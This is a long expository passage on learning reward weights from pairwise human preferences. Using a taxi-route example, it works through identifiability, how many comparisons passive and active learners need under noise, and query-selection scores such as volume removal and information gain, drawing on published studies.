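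### When an unidentified direction does no harm

Confusing the weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) with (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) does no harm for the old car, because both rank every route it can drive in the same order. The unidentified part of the weights cancels whenever the options in use differ only in directions that the questions also covered. Drago and colleagues similarly distinguish a reward that serves only to train one policy, which has to be accurate where the best policy leads, from a reward meant for a new machine or a changed environment, which has to be accurate everywhere.

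Under Skalse and colleagues' rule, ambiguity is harmless if all the rewards that fit the feedback lead to the same outcome. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this is often hard to verify and that a yes-or-no test ignores how bad a failure would be. They propose calculating the loss each choice would cause under every reward that fits the feedback, then making the choice whose worst loss is smallest.

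For weights (0.5, 0.5 − t, t), the new car's route is better than the old car's by 0.25 − 0.9t. If the company sends the new car, its worst loss is 0.2, at t = 0.5. If it sends the old car, the loss can approach 0.25 as t approaches zero. The cautious choice is therefore the new car, which happens to suit the true rider. Lazzati and Metelli note that most methods instead pick an arbitrary reward that fits the data and act as if it were true. A company that picked (0.5, 0.1, 0.4) this way would have sent the old car. Still, a possible loss of 0.2 is large when only 0.08 separates routes A and B, so the calculation is mainly a reason to ask a few riders about the new car first. The company can learn that it needs to ask them before it buys the car, because it needs only the routes' features to check whether the new routes differ in directions that the old ones never covered.

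## How many questions are needed, and what is lost when they cannot be invented?

The number of comparisons a learner needs depends on what it has to learn. The taxi company might want to know the rider's answer to every comparison on a fixed list, to predict which of two routes the rider will pick on an ordinary day, or to learn the weights themselves for use with a car it has not bought yet. The number also depends on who picks the questions and how often the rider answers incorrectly. A theorem usually covers one combination of these factors, and its number can be wrong by a factor of thousands for another.

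Below, m is the number of features (three for the taxi), ε is the maximum acceptable error, and δ is the maximum acceptable probability of exceeding it.

### Comparisons the learner does not choose

Suppose the company has only a log of past choices, in which the rider chose between two routes that the company did not select. Learning theorists call this passive learning. For a rider who makes no errors, Ge and colleagues show that about (m + log(1/δ))/ε recorded choices are enough to predict all but a fraction ε of future ones, if future pairs come from the same source. The learner only has to find weights that match the log. Weights that mispredict more than 5 per cent of pairs have less than a 1 per cent chance of matching 100 random ones (0.95¹⁰⁰ is 0.006). The formula includes m because more features allow more ways of being wrong. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the taxi needs about 120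 recorded choices, up to a constant factor.

Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2020), in *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, give the same expression as the standard rate for passive learning in general, and it is both an upper and a lower bound. If the source of pairs is unfavourable, no analysis of the log will improve on it by more than a constant factor.

For some sources of questions, no number of error-free answers is enough to recover the weights. In Ge and colleagues' proof, one option in every pair is better on every feature, so with non-negative weights every answer is known in advance. A rider who cares only about speed and a rider who cares only about smoothness would give identical answers. Their weights, (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), are about 1.41 apart, so any estimate is at least about 0.71 away from one of them, however many answers are collected. Predicting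 answers from the same source is still trivial, because the better option is always chosen.

A log reveals little about the weights if, in every pair, one option gains as much speed as it loses in smoothness, because only the first answer narrows the weights down. Error-free answers recover the weights only if the cuts they make in the space of possible weights close in on the true weights from all sides. A passive learner cannot ensure this because it does not choose the questions.

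### Noisy answers in the log

Ge and colleagues also prove that no learner can guarantee good predictions for every source of pairs using only a number of examples polynomial in 1/ε. This holds if the choice probability passes smoothly through one half when two options are equally good, as it does under Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller. Their proof uses a source that supplies the same nearly tied pair over and over. For example, if two routes differ by 0.001 in reward, the rider with β = 10 picks the better one 50.25 per cent of the time, and the company needs over 100,000 answers before the majority has a 95 per cent chance of being right. The number of answers needed grows without limit as the gap shrinks.

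This is less alarming than it sounds, because the source is a worst case built for the chosen ε, and because the error measure counts a wrong prediction on a near-tie as a full mistake, even though acting on it would leave the rider only 0.001 worse off. When the pairs are spread out, so that no thin slice of the space of feature differences holds too many of them, Ge and colleagues recover a polynomial guarantee that covers both standard noise models, though the power of 1/ε may be high.

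Bradley–Terry noise also makes a guarantee about the weights possible. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, estimate the weights by maximum likelihood, which picks the ŵ that makes the recorded answers most probable. They fold β into the weights, so w in their bound stands for the product βw. With n comparisons in the log, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

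√((ŵ − w)ᵀ Σ (ŵ − w)) ≤ C √((m + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n)).

Here C is a constant and Σ, the covariance matrix of the differences, is the average of ΔΔᵀ over the log. If Σ has no inverse, the bound may need a small correction term. The left side is the root-mean-square value of (ŵ − w)·Δ over the log, so the bound limits the typical error in predicted reward differences on whichever pairs the log contains.

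Turning that bound into one on the weights requires the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, which is the average of (u·Δ)² for the unit vector u along which the recorded pairs differ least. Dividing the right side by the square root of this eigenvalue bounds the distance between ŵ and w, so the required number of comparisons grows as 1/ε² and as one over the eigenvalue. If the three features vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the smallest eigenvalue is 1/6. For the old car, whose smoothness always equals 1 − speed, it is zero, so the bound does not limit the error in the unidentified direction.

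The company can now learn from the earlier source that no learner could use. Suppose the better route is always better on each feature by an independent random amount between 0 and 0.5. The smallest eigenvalue is then 1/48, so by this bound the company needs eight times as many comparisons as with independent features. That number is still finite, as long as the company knows β and the Bradley–Terry model is right. Ge and colleagues extend the guarantee to other noise models whose choice curve bends enough on a logarithmic scale.

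The constant γ reflects how lopsided a choice could be, and it shrinks exponentially as rewards grow. For the taxi rider, β times the length of the weight vector is 6.2 and a route's feature vector can reach a length of 1.7, which makes γ about 1/43,000. The bound then multiplies the required number of comparisons by nearly two billion. Most pairs are far less lopsided than this worst case, so the bound shows how the number of comparisons scales but is useless as a sample size. Ge and colleagues leave γ out when they restate the bound.

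A company that only wants to pick good routes has a further problem, because it may badly overestimate the reward of a route that rarely appears in the log. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four options in which choosing the option with the highest estimated reward gives an average loss of at least 0.1, however long the log. They propose a pessimistic rule that scores each option by its lowest reward over all weights within the error bound. In the same case, the loss under this rule shrinks as 1/√n. Following the rule means passing over promising but unfamiliar options, which is sensible when nobody can ask another question.

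### Questions made to order

If the company can construct any comparison it likes and the rider makes no errors, it can use Ge and colleagues' algorithm, which runs a binary search along each of the m − 1 directions in which normalised weights can vary. The algorithm aims to confine the weights to a box with sides of 2ε/√(m − 1), because every point in such a box is within ε of its centre. For three features and ε = 0.05, the sides are 0.071.

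Take the gap between the weights of speed and smoothness, w₁ − w₂, as the first axis. It starts between −1 and 1. The first question cuts at zero and the second at 0.5. The second cut is possible because the weights sum to 1, so that w₁ − w₂ = 0.5 is the same line as 0.5w₁ − 1.5w₂ − 0.5w₃ = 0, and these coefficients (or any multiple of them) are the required Δ. Leaving aside whether two routes with that difference exist, the search for the rider with weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) begins like this:

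| Cut at w₁ − w₂ = | Δ, scaled to fit | Range left for w₁ − w₂ | Chance of a right answer if β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, −1, 0) | 0 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | (0.33, −1, −0.33) | 0 to 0.5 | 0.88 |
| 0.25 | (0.60, −1, −0.20) | 0 to 0.25 | 0.60 |
| 0.125 | (0.78, −1, −0.11) | 0.125 to 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 0.1875 | (0.68, −1, −0.16) | 0.1875 to 0.25 | 0.53 |

After five answers the strip is narrow enough, and four similar questions about clearance complete the estimate. The centre of the remaining region is about (0.52, 0.30, 0.18), which is 0.03 from the true weights. No rider would need more than ten questions. Halving ε adds at most two questions, one per axis, but doubles the length of log a passive learner needs even for prediction. In general the number of questions is O(m log(√m/ε)), and ten features at the same accuracy take at most 54. No method could do much better, because each answer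 carries at most one bit and there are roughly (1/ε)^(m−1) distinguishable sets of weights.

Shi and Knox reach nearly the same rate with a cutting-plane method from convex optimisation. They treat the consistent set as a solid with flat sides, compute a point near its middle and ask a question whose cut passes through that point. This takes O(m log κ) questions, where κ = mR/ε and R is the size of the box that initially contains the weights. For the middle point, they recommend the analytic centre, which keeps away from all the sides at once, when there are few features. They prefer the volumetric centre when answers are very hard to get, because it removes more volume per question. Their paper reports no experiments with either.

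Cutting-plane bounds of this kind generally guarantee that the remaining region becomes too small to hold a ball of radius ε. A long, thin region can meet this condition even if its ends are far apart. The centre fixes one point on the cut but not the cut's direction, so a learner must also vary the direction to get accurate weights. The axis-by-axis search does this automatically.

Shi and Knox list as an advantage that their constraints can never conflict. Every cut passes through the inside of the set of consistent weights, so some weights remain whichever answer the rider gives. This becomes a weakness if the rider sometimes answers wrongly, because the answers after a mistake will still agree with some weights and the company gets no warning. The last column of the table shows how likely mistakes are. With β = 10, the rider has only a 16 per cent chance of getting all five answers right.

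### Repetition and its price

To guard against noise, Ge and colleagues repeat questions and take a majority vote over the answers. If the vote is too close to call, the algorithm treats the weights as lying near the current cut and moves on to the next axis. This stopping rule is sensible, because the rider finds a question nearly impossible to answer when the weights lie near its cut. The rule would probably apply to the fifth question in the table.

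The number of repeats grows as 1/(p₀ − ½)², where p₀ is the chance of a right answer when the weights are ε/√(m − 1) from the cut. For the taxi rider, p₀ is about 0.59 if Δ has length 1. The formula in their proof then requires about 2,800 repeats of each question to get ten questions right with 95 per cent confidence. The formula overestimates the number needed, but a direct calculation with the same stopping rule still gives close to 900 repeats per question, or nearly 9,000 answers in all.

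Ge and colleagues state that fewer questions are needed under Bradley–Terry noise, with the number growing only as √m/ε, and conclude that invented questions are better than passively logged data. That rate does not follow from their theorem. With β = 1, the logistic curve has a slope of ¼ at zero, so p₀ − ½ is about ε/(4√(m − 1)), and 1/(p₀ − ½)² is about 16(m − 1)/ε². The dependence on ε is then no better than in Zhu and colleagues' bound for data that the learner did not choose.

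By a rough calculation, inventing the questions greatly reduces the number needed in this case. Suppose the three features vary independently and evenly from 0 to 1 and the company knows that β = 10. Under the usual large-sample approximation for maximum likelihood, about 1,200 random comparisons would put the estimate within 0.05 of this rider's weights with 95 per cent confidence. That is far fewer than the 9,000 answers of the voting scheme, largely because voting reduces hundreds of answers to a single yes or no. If the company instead alternated between Δ = (1, −1, −1) and Δ = (0.2, −1, 1), which are long and exactly tied for this rider, and fitted the weights to all the answers at once, about 85 would be enough. It would need some extra answers to discover which pairs are nearly tied.

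Inventing questions therefore reduces the number needed by a factor of about 14 here. Halving ε quadruples both 85 and 1,200, so this factor stays the same, and inventing questions no longer has the exponential advantage it has in the error-free case. The factor would be larger if the random comparisons covered some direction poorly, and their coverage can be arbitrarily poor.

The exponential advantage can survive under a different kind of noise. *Near-Optimal Active Learning of Halfspaces via Query Synthesis in the Noisy Setting* (Chen, Hassani and Karbasi, 2016) assumes that the person gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability ρ, however close the question is. It splits the problem into m − 1 searches, each over a circle of possible directions. In each search, the learner keeps a probability distribution over the circle and asks the question that divides the probability in half.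 It then multiplies the probability in the half favoured by the answer by 2(1 − ρ) and the probability in the other half by 2ρ, and divides again. Neither half is ruled out, so the search can recover from a wrong answer. The method needs O(m(log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))) questions in total, and the paper proves that majority voting is slower.

With an error rate of ρ = 0.3, every answer carries about 0.12 bits, even as the search closes in. Under Bradley–Terry, ρ approaches one half as the search closes in, so each answer carries less information. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) reports that exponential savings typically appear only for fairly simple models, such as linear ones, and under favourable noise, such as Massart noise, where the error rate stays below one half by a fixed margin. The number of questions a linear reward needs therefore depends on how people answer when two options are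 almost equally good.

### Choosing from a fixed pool

Most companies cannot construct arbitrary routes and do not want to wait for whatever turns up. They can choose which comparisons to show the rider from a pool of n. In *Analysis of a greedy active learning strategy* (2004), Dasgupta showed that choosing sometimes brings no benefit, even when the answers are error-free.

His argument uses points on a circle and a straight line that separates positive points from negative ones. For any point on the circle, some line separates it from all the others. Suppose the learner has asked about every point but one and has heard "negative" each time. The last point could still be either, so the learner has to ask about it too. Even to label all but a fraction ε of the points correctly, the learner still needs about 1/ε labels in the worst case, the same dependence on ε as in passive learning.

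A comparison is not quite the same problem, because the plane w·Δ = 0 always passes through the origin, whereas Dasgupta's line can lie anywhere. A coordinate with the same value in every comparison removes this difference, since its weight then shifts the line. Imagine ten comparisons with

Δ = (cos θ, sin θ, −1), for θ = 0°, 10°, …, 90°.

Each comparison sets a quick or smooth trip that passes close to pedestrians against a slow, jerky one that keeps well clear. A rider with weights (0.36, 0.21, 0.43) picks the safer trip every time. A rider with weights (0.368, 0.212, 0.420) does the same except at θ = 30°. For each of the other angles, there is a similar rider whose only exception is at that angle, so a company that has seen a rider pick the safer trip nine times still has to ask the tenth question. A pool of 10,000 such comparisons could take 10,000 questions.

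These two riders have weights only 0.013 apart, so for most purposes they can be treated as the same. Finding the one pair on which they differ matters only to a company that wants to label the whole pool. If the estimated weights are within ε of the true ones, they can misjudge only pairs whose true reward gap is at most ε times the length of Δ, so each wrong choice lowers the rider's reward by at most that much. The number of such pairs depends on the pool.

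The circle result also assumes the worst possible rider. Dasgupta shows that if every possible labelling is equally likely to be correct, the expected number of questions falls to O(log n). Most riders make exceptions for a sizeable stretch of the circle, so a few questions are enough to find an exception, and binary search then locates the ends of the stretch. He also analyses the greedy rule that many practical methods approximate, which is to ask the question that splits the remaining labellings most evenly. When all labellings are equally likely, this rule needs on average at most 4 ln N times as many questions as the best strategy, where N is the number of possible labellings. For 1,000 points on a circle, N is about a million and the factor is about 55, which is a weak guarantee in practice.

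The distribution of the pool matters as much as the rider. Hopkins and colleagues review results for planes through the origin, which is where ordinary comparisons put them. If the pool comes from a well-spread distribution centred at zero, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution over a ball, an active learner can predict well with exponentially fewer labels than a passive one. The pool is easy to centre, because swapping the two options flips the sign of Δ, but it is harder to spread out. In the ten comparisons above, every Δ has exactly the same loss of clearance, and swapping the options only adds the mirror image of each Δ.

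### When only a few trade-offs are possible

Another way to reduce the number of questions is to assume more about the rider. In *Actively Learning Halfspaces without Synthetic Data*, Black, Larsen and colleagues (2025) assume that the separating plane faces one of D known directions and has an unknown threshold. In the taxi example, the company has a list of D possible ratios between the weights of speed and smoothness but does not know the weight of clearance, and every comparison in the pool has the same clearance gap. They prove that labelling the whole pool then takes Θ(D + log n) questions, for any pool large enough that this bound is smaller than n.

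Both terms are unavoidable in the worst case. Each of the D directions might be the one that isolates a single comparison, and finding a threshold among n ordered items takes log₂ n questions even if the direction is known. The obvious method runs a separate binary search for each direction and takes about D log n questions. Their algorithm runs the searches together, picking questions so that a constant number of answers either rules out one direction or shrinks the set of unlabelled comparisons by a constant factor. With 20 candidate ratios and 1,000 comparisons, D + log₂ n is about 30 and D log₂ n is about 200, before constant factors.

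The list has to be short, even if the ratio is known approximately. Black and colleagues point out that the circle argument still works if the directions fill an arbitrarily narrow cone, because even a narrow cone contains infinitely many directions. A company that knows the ratio of speed to smoothness to within 1 per cent could therefore still have to ask every question in a pool, but only if the comparisons' own ratios all fell within that 1 per cent.

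Their method also has a version that predicts all but a fraction ε of the answers even if some answers are wrong, but this adds a factor of log D. The wrong answers may make up at most a small constant times ε of the pool, so more accurate predictions require fewer wrong answers. This covers a rider with a few odd but stable exceptions, but not Bradley–Terry noise, in which the same question can get different answers on different days.

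### How much invention helps in general

Invented questions remove the difficulty of the circle, because the company can vary the clearance gap and run a binary search on how much clearance the rider will give up. Black and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm that labels any pool of n comparisons on m features with roughly m log n invented questions, which is about 30 for three features and 1,000 comparisons. The algorithm invents only the questions and leaves the pool unchanged.

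Wang and Dughmi (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*, ask which kinds of model show this gain. For lines in a plane, they find that predicting with error ε takes Θ(1/ε) labels from a pool but only Θ(ln(1/ε)) invented questions. At ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, that is 1,000 labels versus about 7 questions. Inventing questions doesn't help with intervals on a line. If a rider accepts only a narrow, unknown band of cabin temperatures, asking about a temperature outside the band gives no hint of where the band is, so the company has to try one temperature after another. Search is fast with a linear reward because the answer to one question constrains the answers to distant ones.

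Which questions the learner may invent also matters. Hopkins and colleagues prove that if the options fill a ball and the learner may ask only about points inside it, finding a separating plane with an unknown threshold still takes a number of labels that grows as a power of 1/ε, and in two dimensions that power is one third. Wang and Dughmi's result is for a square. Any line that cuts a piece off a square also cuts off a corner, so four questions, one about each corner, reveal whether the line crosses the square. A disc has no corners to check. Inventing questions therefore helps much less when the difference set lacks the extreme differences.

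Wang and Dughmi also look for a general test of when inventing questions exponentially reduces the number needed. The number of questions it takes to confirm an answer someone else supplied is not a reliable test. They show this with a family of curves made of four straight pieces, in which two questions confirm the right curve but finding it takes a number of questions polynomial in 1/ε. They conjecture that the exponential gain depends on whether a constant number of questions can always halve the remaining possibilities, but prove this only for models that come very close to the one-bit-per-question limit. Linear models are already known to allow fast search, so the conjecture matters more to a designer considering a richer reward. The paper assumes error-free answers throughout.

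### A pool with noisy answers

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, study how to find the preferred option in every pair from a fixed pool under Bradley–Terry noise. Standard methods ask about the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain. Zhu and colleagues suggest one such rule, which picks the pair whose Δ the past questions covered worst. Zhao and Jun object that uncertainty about the size of the difference is harmless if its sign is already clear. Suppose the company estimates that one difference lies between 0.1 and 0.9 and another between −0.02 and 0.03. The first interval is 16 times as wide, but only the second pair still needs answers, because its interval includes zero.

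Their method therefore divides the uncertainty of each w·Δ by the size of w·Δ and allocates questions to make the largest of these ratios as small as possible. The true reward differences w·Δ are unknown at the start, so the learner uses estimates. The number of answers needed is modest when all the differences are large, but when some pair is nearly tied, it grows as one over the square of that pair's difference. A matching lower bound shows that the main term in this number is close to the best possible, up to a constant that depends on how large the reward differences can get. On real preference data and in simulations, the method needed fewer labels than existing methods.

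The method assumes that no pair is exactly tied, because no number of answers could settle which option is better. For the same reason, most of the answers go to nearly tied pairs, where a wrong choice barely affects the rider. If the smallest gap in the pool falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the company may need 100 times as many answers to avoid a mistake worth 0.001 to the rider. The company needs these answers if it wants the whole pool in the right order, but it can stop much earlier if it only has to choose good routes.

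## Why are the most informative questions often hard to answer?

A company that keeps halving the set of weights consistent with a rider's answers soon asks about routes that the rider values almost equally, because the cuts get closer to the true weights.

Even the first question can be both informative and hard to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast to reach for a plate. Its owner's favourite speed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 metres per second. If the robot asks whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better, a correct answer rules out half of the possible speeds, but the owner can't tell the two apart.

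A choice between 2 and 8 metres per second would rule out the same half of the possible favourite speeds as a choice between 4.9 and 5.1. Suppose the owner's reward for a speed v is −(v − v*)², where v* is the favourite speed. Apart from a constant, this is a linear reward with features v and v² and weights 2v* and −1. The reward of 5.1 minus that of 4.9 is 0.4(v* − 5), and the reward of 8 minus that of 2 is 12(v* − 5). Both differences change sign at v* = 5, but the second is 30 times as large. With β = 0.25, an owner whose favourite speed is 7 would choose 5.1 over 4.9 only 55 per cent of the time, but 8 over 2 more than 99 per cent of the time.

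At the start, a question can halve the possibilities and still be easy to answer. The robot needs a way to score questions that separates these easy ones from equally informative ones that are hard to answer.

### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues chose their driving comparisons by a score called volume removal. After each noisy answer, the learner multiplies the plausibility of each w by P(answer | w), which is never more than 1, so the total plausibility shrinks. The volume removed is the amount lost before the learner rescales what is left to sum to 1.

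Let p_A be the learner's probability that the person will choose A, averaged over all the weights it still considers possible, and let p_B = 1 − p_A. If the person chooses A, a fraction p_A of the volume remains, and this happens with probability p_A. The expected volume removed is therefore

V = 1 − p_A² − p_B².

It reaches its maximum of ½ when p_A and p_B are equal. Bıyık and colleagues point out that a comparison between two identical options achieves this maximum. The person picks either copy half the time whatever the weights are, so the answer halves the plausibility of every w, and rescaling restores all of it. Half the volume has gone and the learner knows nothing new. (The proof in the paper squares the probabilities before averaging them over the weights, which gives a different score, but identical options maximise both.)

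The flaw comes from treating noisy answers as cuts. When a person makes no errors and the options differ, a cut removes volume permanently.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in practice. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the many local peaks of V. In their account, the search usually stops at one of these peaks, which may be a useful question, before it finds the useless global maximum.

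### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues proposed choosing questions by information gain instead, the expected drop in uncertainty about the weights:

I = H(w) − E[H(w | answer)].

H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits, and E is an average over the possible answers. The weights tell the learner exactly as much about the answer as the answer tells it about the weights, so the same quantity can be written the other way round:

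I = H(answer) − E[H(answer | w)],

where the average is now over the weights. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will choose. The second is the person's own uncertainty, meaning how unpredictable the choice would be to someone who knew the weights. A question scores well if the learner can't predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

Suppose the taxi company has narrowed its rider's weights down to two equally likely candidates. One favors speed, with weights (0.547, 0.253, 0.2), and the other favors smoothness, with weights (0.253, 0.547, 0.2). β is 10 in both cases.

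| Question | Δ | P(A), speed lover | P(A), smoothness lover | Volume removed | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied | (0.25, 0.25, −1) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Short | (0.1, −0.1, 0) | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.015 bits |
| Long | (1, −1, 0) | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.71 bits |

In all three rows the company gives each answer a probability of one half, so H(answer) is 1 bit and volume removal scores the questions equally. For the long question, the person's uncertainty is −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05, or 0.29 bits, so the answer provides 0.71 bits of information. For the tied question, the person's uncertainty is 1 bit, so the answer provides no information. The short question makes the same cut as the long one but provides about a forty-sixth of the information.

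Any passenger could tell the routes in the tied question apart, but they are equally good under both candidates. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey et al., 2025), a paper on teaching legged robots to walk, also notes that people can struggle to choose between two movements that look quite different if both are about equally good or bad.

Maximising information gain can lead to harder questions once the remaining candidates are similar. Suppose further answers leave the candidates (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.45, 0.35, 0.2). With Δ = (1, −1, 0), they predict that the person will choose A with probabilities 0.88 and 0.73, and the gain is 0.026 bits. With Δ = (1, −1, −0.75), the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, so the person would find the question harder under either candidate, but the gain is 0.044 bits. A learner that maximises information gain will therefore ask the harder question. Information gain penalises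 difficulty only for the information it loses, and at this stage an easy question loses even more because its answer is too predictable. Bıyık and colleagues mention that giving the person's uncertainty extra weight could make questions easier still, but leave this to further research.

They also claimed that choosing the best next question each time comes close to the best possible sequence of questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the work, says that information gain has no such guarantee. It lacks adaptive submodularity, a mathematical property that the proof relies on when each question depends on earlier answers. Volume removal has a guarantee, but it applies to volume before rescaling, which indicates little about learning. The case for information gain is therefore based on experiments.

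### The experiments of 2019

Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract system with linear dynamics, a car driving near another vehicle, a robot tossing an object towards baskets, and a Fetch robot (a wheeled robot with one arm) reaching past obstacles. For each task, both methods chose questions from a pool of 500,000 random comparisons. The answers came from 100 simulated people with random weights. Learning was faster with information gain on every task. The simulated people also made fewer mistakes, averaging between 2.8 and 3.5, compared with 5.1 to 6.0 under volume removal, and the difference was largest in the early questions. These people followed the choice model that the learner assumed, so the simulations show how much information gain helps when that model is right.

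The researchers then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Participants first ranked the features, described in plain language, to encourage them to answer consistently. Each answered 30 questions, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each question. After every question, they rated how easy it was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

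Participants found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. Volume removal produced several pairs that they could not distinguish. Information gain largely avoided such pairs, although the difference was statistically significant only for driving and tossing. At the end of those two tasks, participants watched one trajectory optimised for each set of learned weights, and on average they preferred the one from information gain. The researchers skipped this step for the Fetch robot because the optimisation would have taken too long.

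The final comparison is the most useful result because people judged the behaviour against their own wishes rather than weights an experimenter had assigned. But the samples are small, and ranking the features beforehand may have made people's answers more orderly.

The 2020 paper reports another study with a physical Fetch robot, in which 15 people gave one demonstration and then answered 15 comparisons chosen by volume removal. They preferred the result to that of a system trained on five demonstrations, but did not rate the comparisons as easier than demonstrating, even though many had struggled with the controls. Several complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each question, and one found it "tricky" to work out what they were being asked.

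### Allowing "about equal"

A person who has no preference could also be allowed to say so. Bıyık and colleagues add a third answer, "about equal", and a number δ ≥ 0 for the smallest difference that the person notices. With z = βw·Δ, the probabilities are

P(A) = σ(z − δ)
P(B) = σ(−z − δ)
P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) P(A) P(B).

With δ = 0, the answer "about equal" never occurs and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. With δ = 1, the value used in the simulations, a person facing an exact tie says "about equal" 46 per cent of the time and picks each option 27 per cent. At z = 3, the person picks A 88 per cent of the time and says "about equal" 10 per cent.

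The third answer, "about equal", makes weights near the plane w·Δ = 0 more plausible, whereas a choice favours one whole side of the plane. In the simulations, offering this answer reduced mistakes and sped up learning under both scores. Part of the benefit disappeared on three of the four tasks when the researchers discarded the "about equal" answers, so these answers provided information as well as preventing errors. The learner also did better with this option than with forced choices when it had to estimate δ for each person.

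Bıyık and colleagues say that the extra answer stops identical options from maximising volume removal. This is true for δ = 1, but only narrowly, since identical options still reach 96 per cent of the maximum. At δ = ln 2 (about 0.69), all three answers to a question with identical options have a probability of one third, so this useless question maximises volume removal again.

All of this evidence comes from simulated people, because the human participants had to choose A or B and could not answer "about equal". A real person might give that answer because the routes look the same, because their advantages balance, or because the choice doesn't matter to them. The model treats all three as a statement about w·Δ.

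### Costs and stopping

Because every question takes up someone's time, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty c from the information gain I. They choose the question with the highest I − c and stop when even that question has a negative value. If c is 0.05 bits for each question the rider answers, the company should ask the long question in the table, which has an information gain of 0.71 bits, and stop when the best question it can find has a gain of 0.044 bits.

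The proof that this rule is optimal treats later questions as if the learner had fixed them in advance. Under that assumption, a later question can't be worth more on average than the best question available now. But if an early answer helps the learner choose a better follow-up, two questions together can be worth the rider's time when neither is worth asking alone, and a learner who follows the rule then stops too soon. Bits are also an awkward unit for the rider's time, because some uncertainty about the weights makes no difference to which route is best.

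The cost can vary from question to question, so a designer can use it to favour questions that are easier to understand. Bıyık and colleagues tried

c = ε − |Δᵢ| + (the largest of the other |Δⱼ|),

where i is the feature on which the options differ most and ε is a constant. The cost is low when the options differ mainly in one feature. In the taxi example, Δ = (1, 0, 0) costs ε − 1 and Δ = (1, −1, 0) costs ε.

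A question about one feature can be clear but uninformative. Of the two candidates in the table, the speed lover picks the faster of two otherwise identical routes 99.6 per cent of the time and the smoothness lover 93 per cent of the time, so the answer yields only 0.03 bits. The discount of 1 outweighs the lost information, so the company would ask this question instead of the one worth 0.71 bits. The discount makes more sense in Bıyık and colleagues' tasks, where weights could be positive or negative and a one-feature comparison could show the sign.

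They set ε using 100 simulated people and tested the stopping rule on 100 other simulated people. The rule came close to the best achievable total of information minus cost. The test had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would find the stopping point reasonable.

### Blurs between a 5 and a 7

Near-ties also occur with real options, but invented options add a separate difficulty because the learner may construct something nobody has had to judge. Around 1990, Baum and Lang studied invented questions using simulated neural networks, with another network providing the answers. On their larger problems, ordinary training got stuck, with about a tenth of the training examples still wrong after 150 hours of computing, and they offered learning from queries as the alternative.

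In 1992 the same two researchers reported trying the approach with people, who had to identify handwritten digits. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) reports that the attempt failed because people gave very inconsistent answers. A typical question showed them a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7.

The blur was hard to classify because it was not a digit and because it lay near the boundary between two categories. Angluin and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people are usually inconsistent about exactly where such boundaries lie. They proposed letting people answer "I don't know" and then accepting any classification of those images. This is sensible for digits, because nobody needs a blur classified. But a reward learner that ignores near-ties loses the information those answers would have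 given about the trade-off.

Choosing questions by information gain can make the options stranger, because it avoids small feature differences and the largest differences are often between extreme options. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) shows a driving question produced this way. In one option the car repeatedly crashes into another vehicle, and in the other it leaves the road and starts driving backwards. The answer would be informative about collision avoidance and staying in lane, but a person who wants neither outcome may have no considered view about which is worse.

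### Showing only sensible behaviour

Katz and colleagues' remedy is to show only trajectories that are optimal for some set of weights. They draw many samples from the current distribution over weights and choose the pair that maximises

p(wᵢ) p(wⱼ) + μ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖.

The first part favours weights that are plausible given the answers so far, the second favours weights that are far apart, and μ sets the balance between them. The learner then computes the best trajectory for each of the two sets of weights and asks which trajectory is better. Fifteen licensed drivers each answered 100 such questions. The study was designed to test learned features, so it did not measure whether these questions were easier to answer than those chosen by information gain. The restriction did not exclude all odd driving. One participant chose many trajectories that went backwards, and the car that learned from those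 answers began by reversing.

Restricting questions to routes that are best for some rider also removes questions, sometimes all of them. If every combination of taxi scores were attainable, the route (1, 1, 1) would be best for any rider who cares about all three features, and the company would have nothing to compare it with. If instead the squares of a route's three scores can sum to at most 1, the best route for a rider has scores proportional to the rider's weights. For the similar candidate weights (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.45, 0.35, 0.2), the best routes are about (0.81, 0.49, 0.32) and (0.74, 0.58, 0.33). A rider with either set of weights prefers their own best route by only 0.004 and so picks it 51 per cent of the time, which means the question yields about 0.0003 bits.

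A comparison between (0.80, 0, 0) and (0, 0.85, 0.52) yields about 0.03 bits, a hundred times as much. But the first route is as jerky and as close to pedestrians as the scale allows, and no sensible rider would choose it. The reward is nearly flat around its maximum, so two good routes for similar riders have nearly the same reward for both riders, while bad routes can differ much more in reward.

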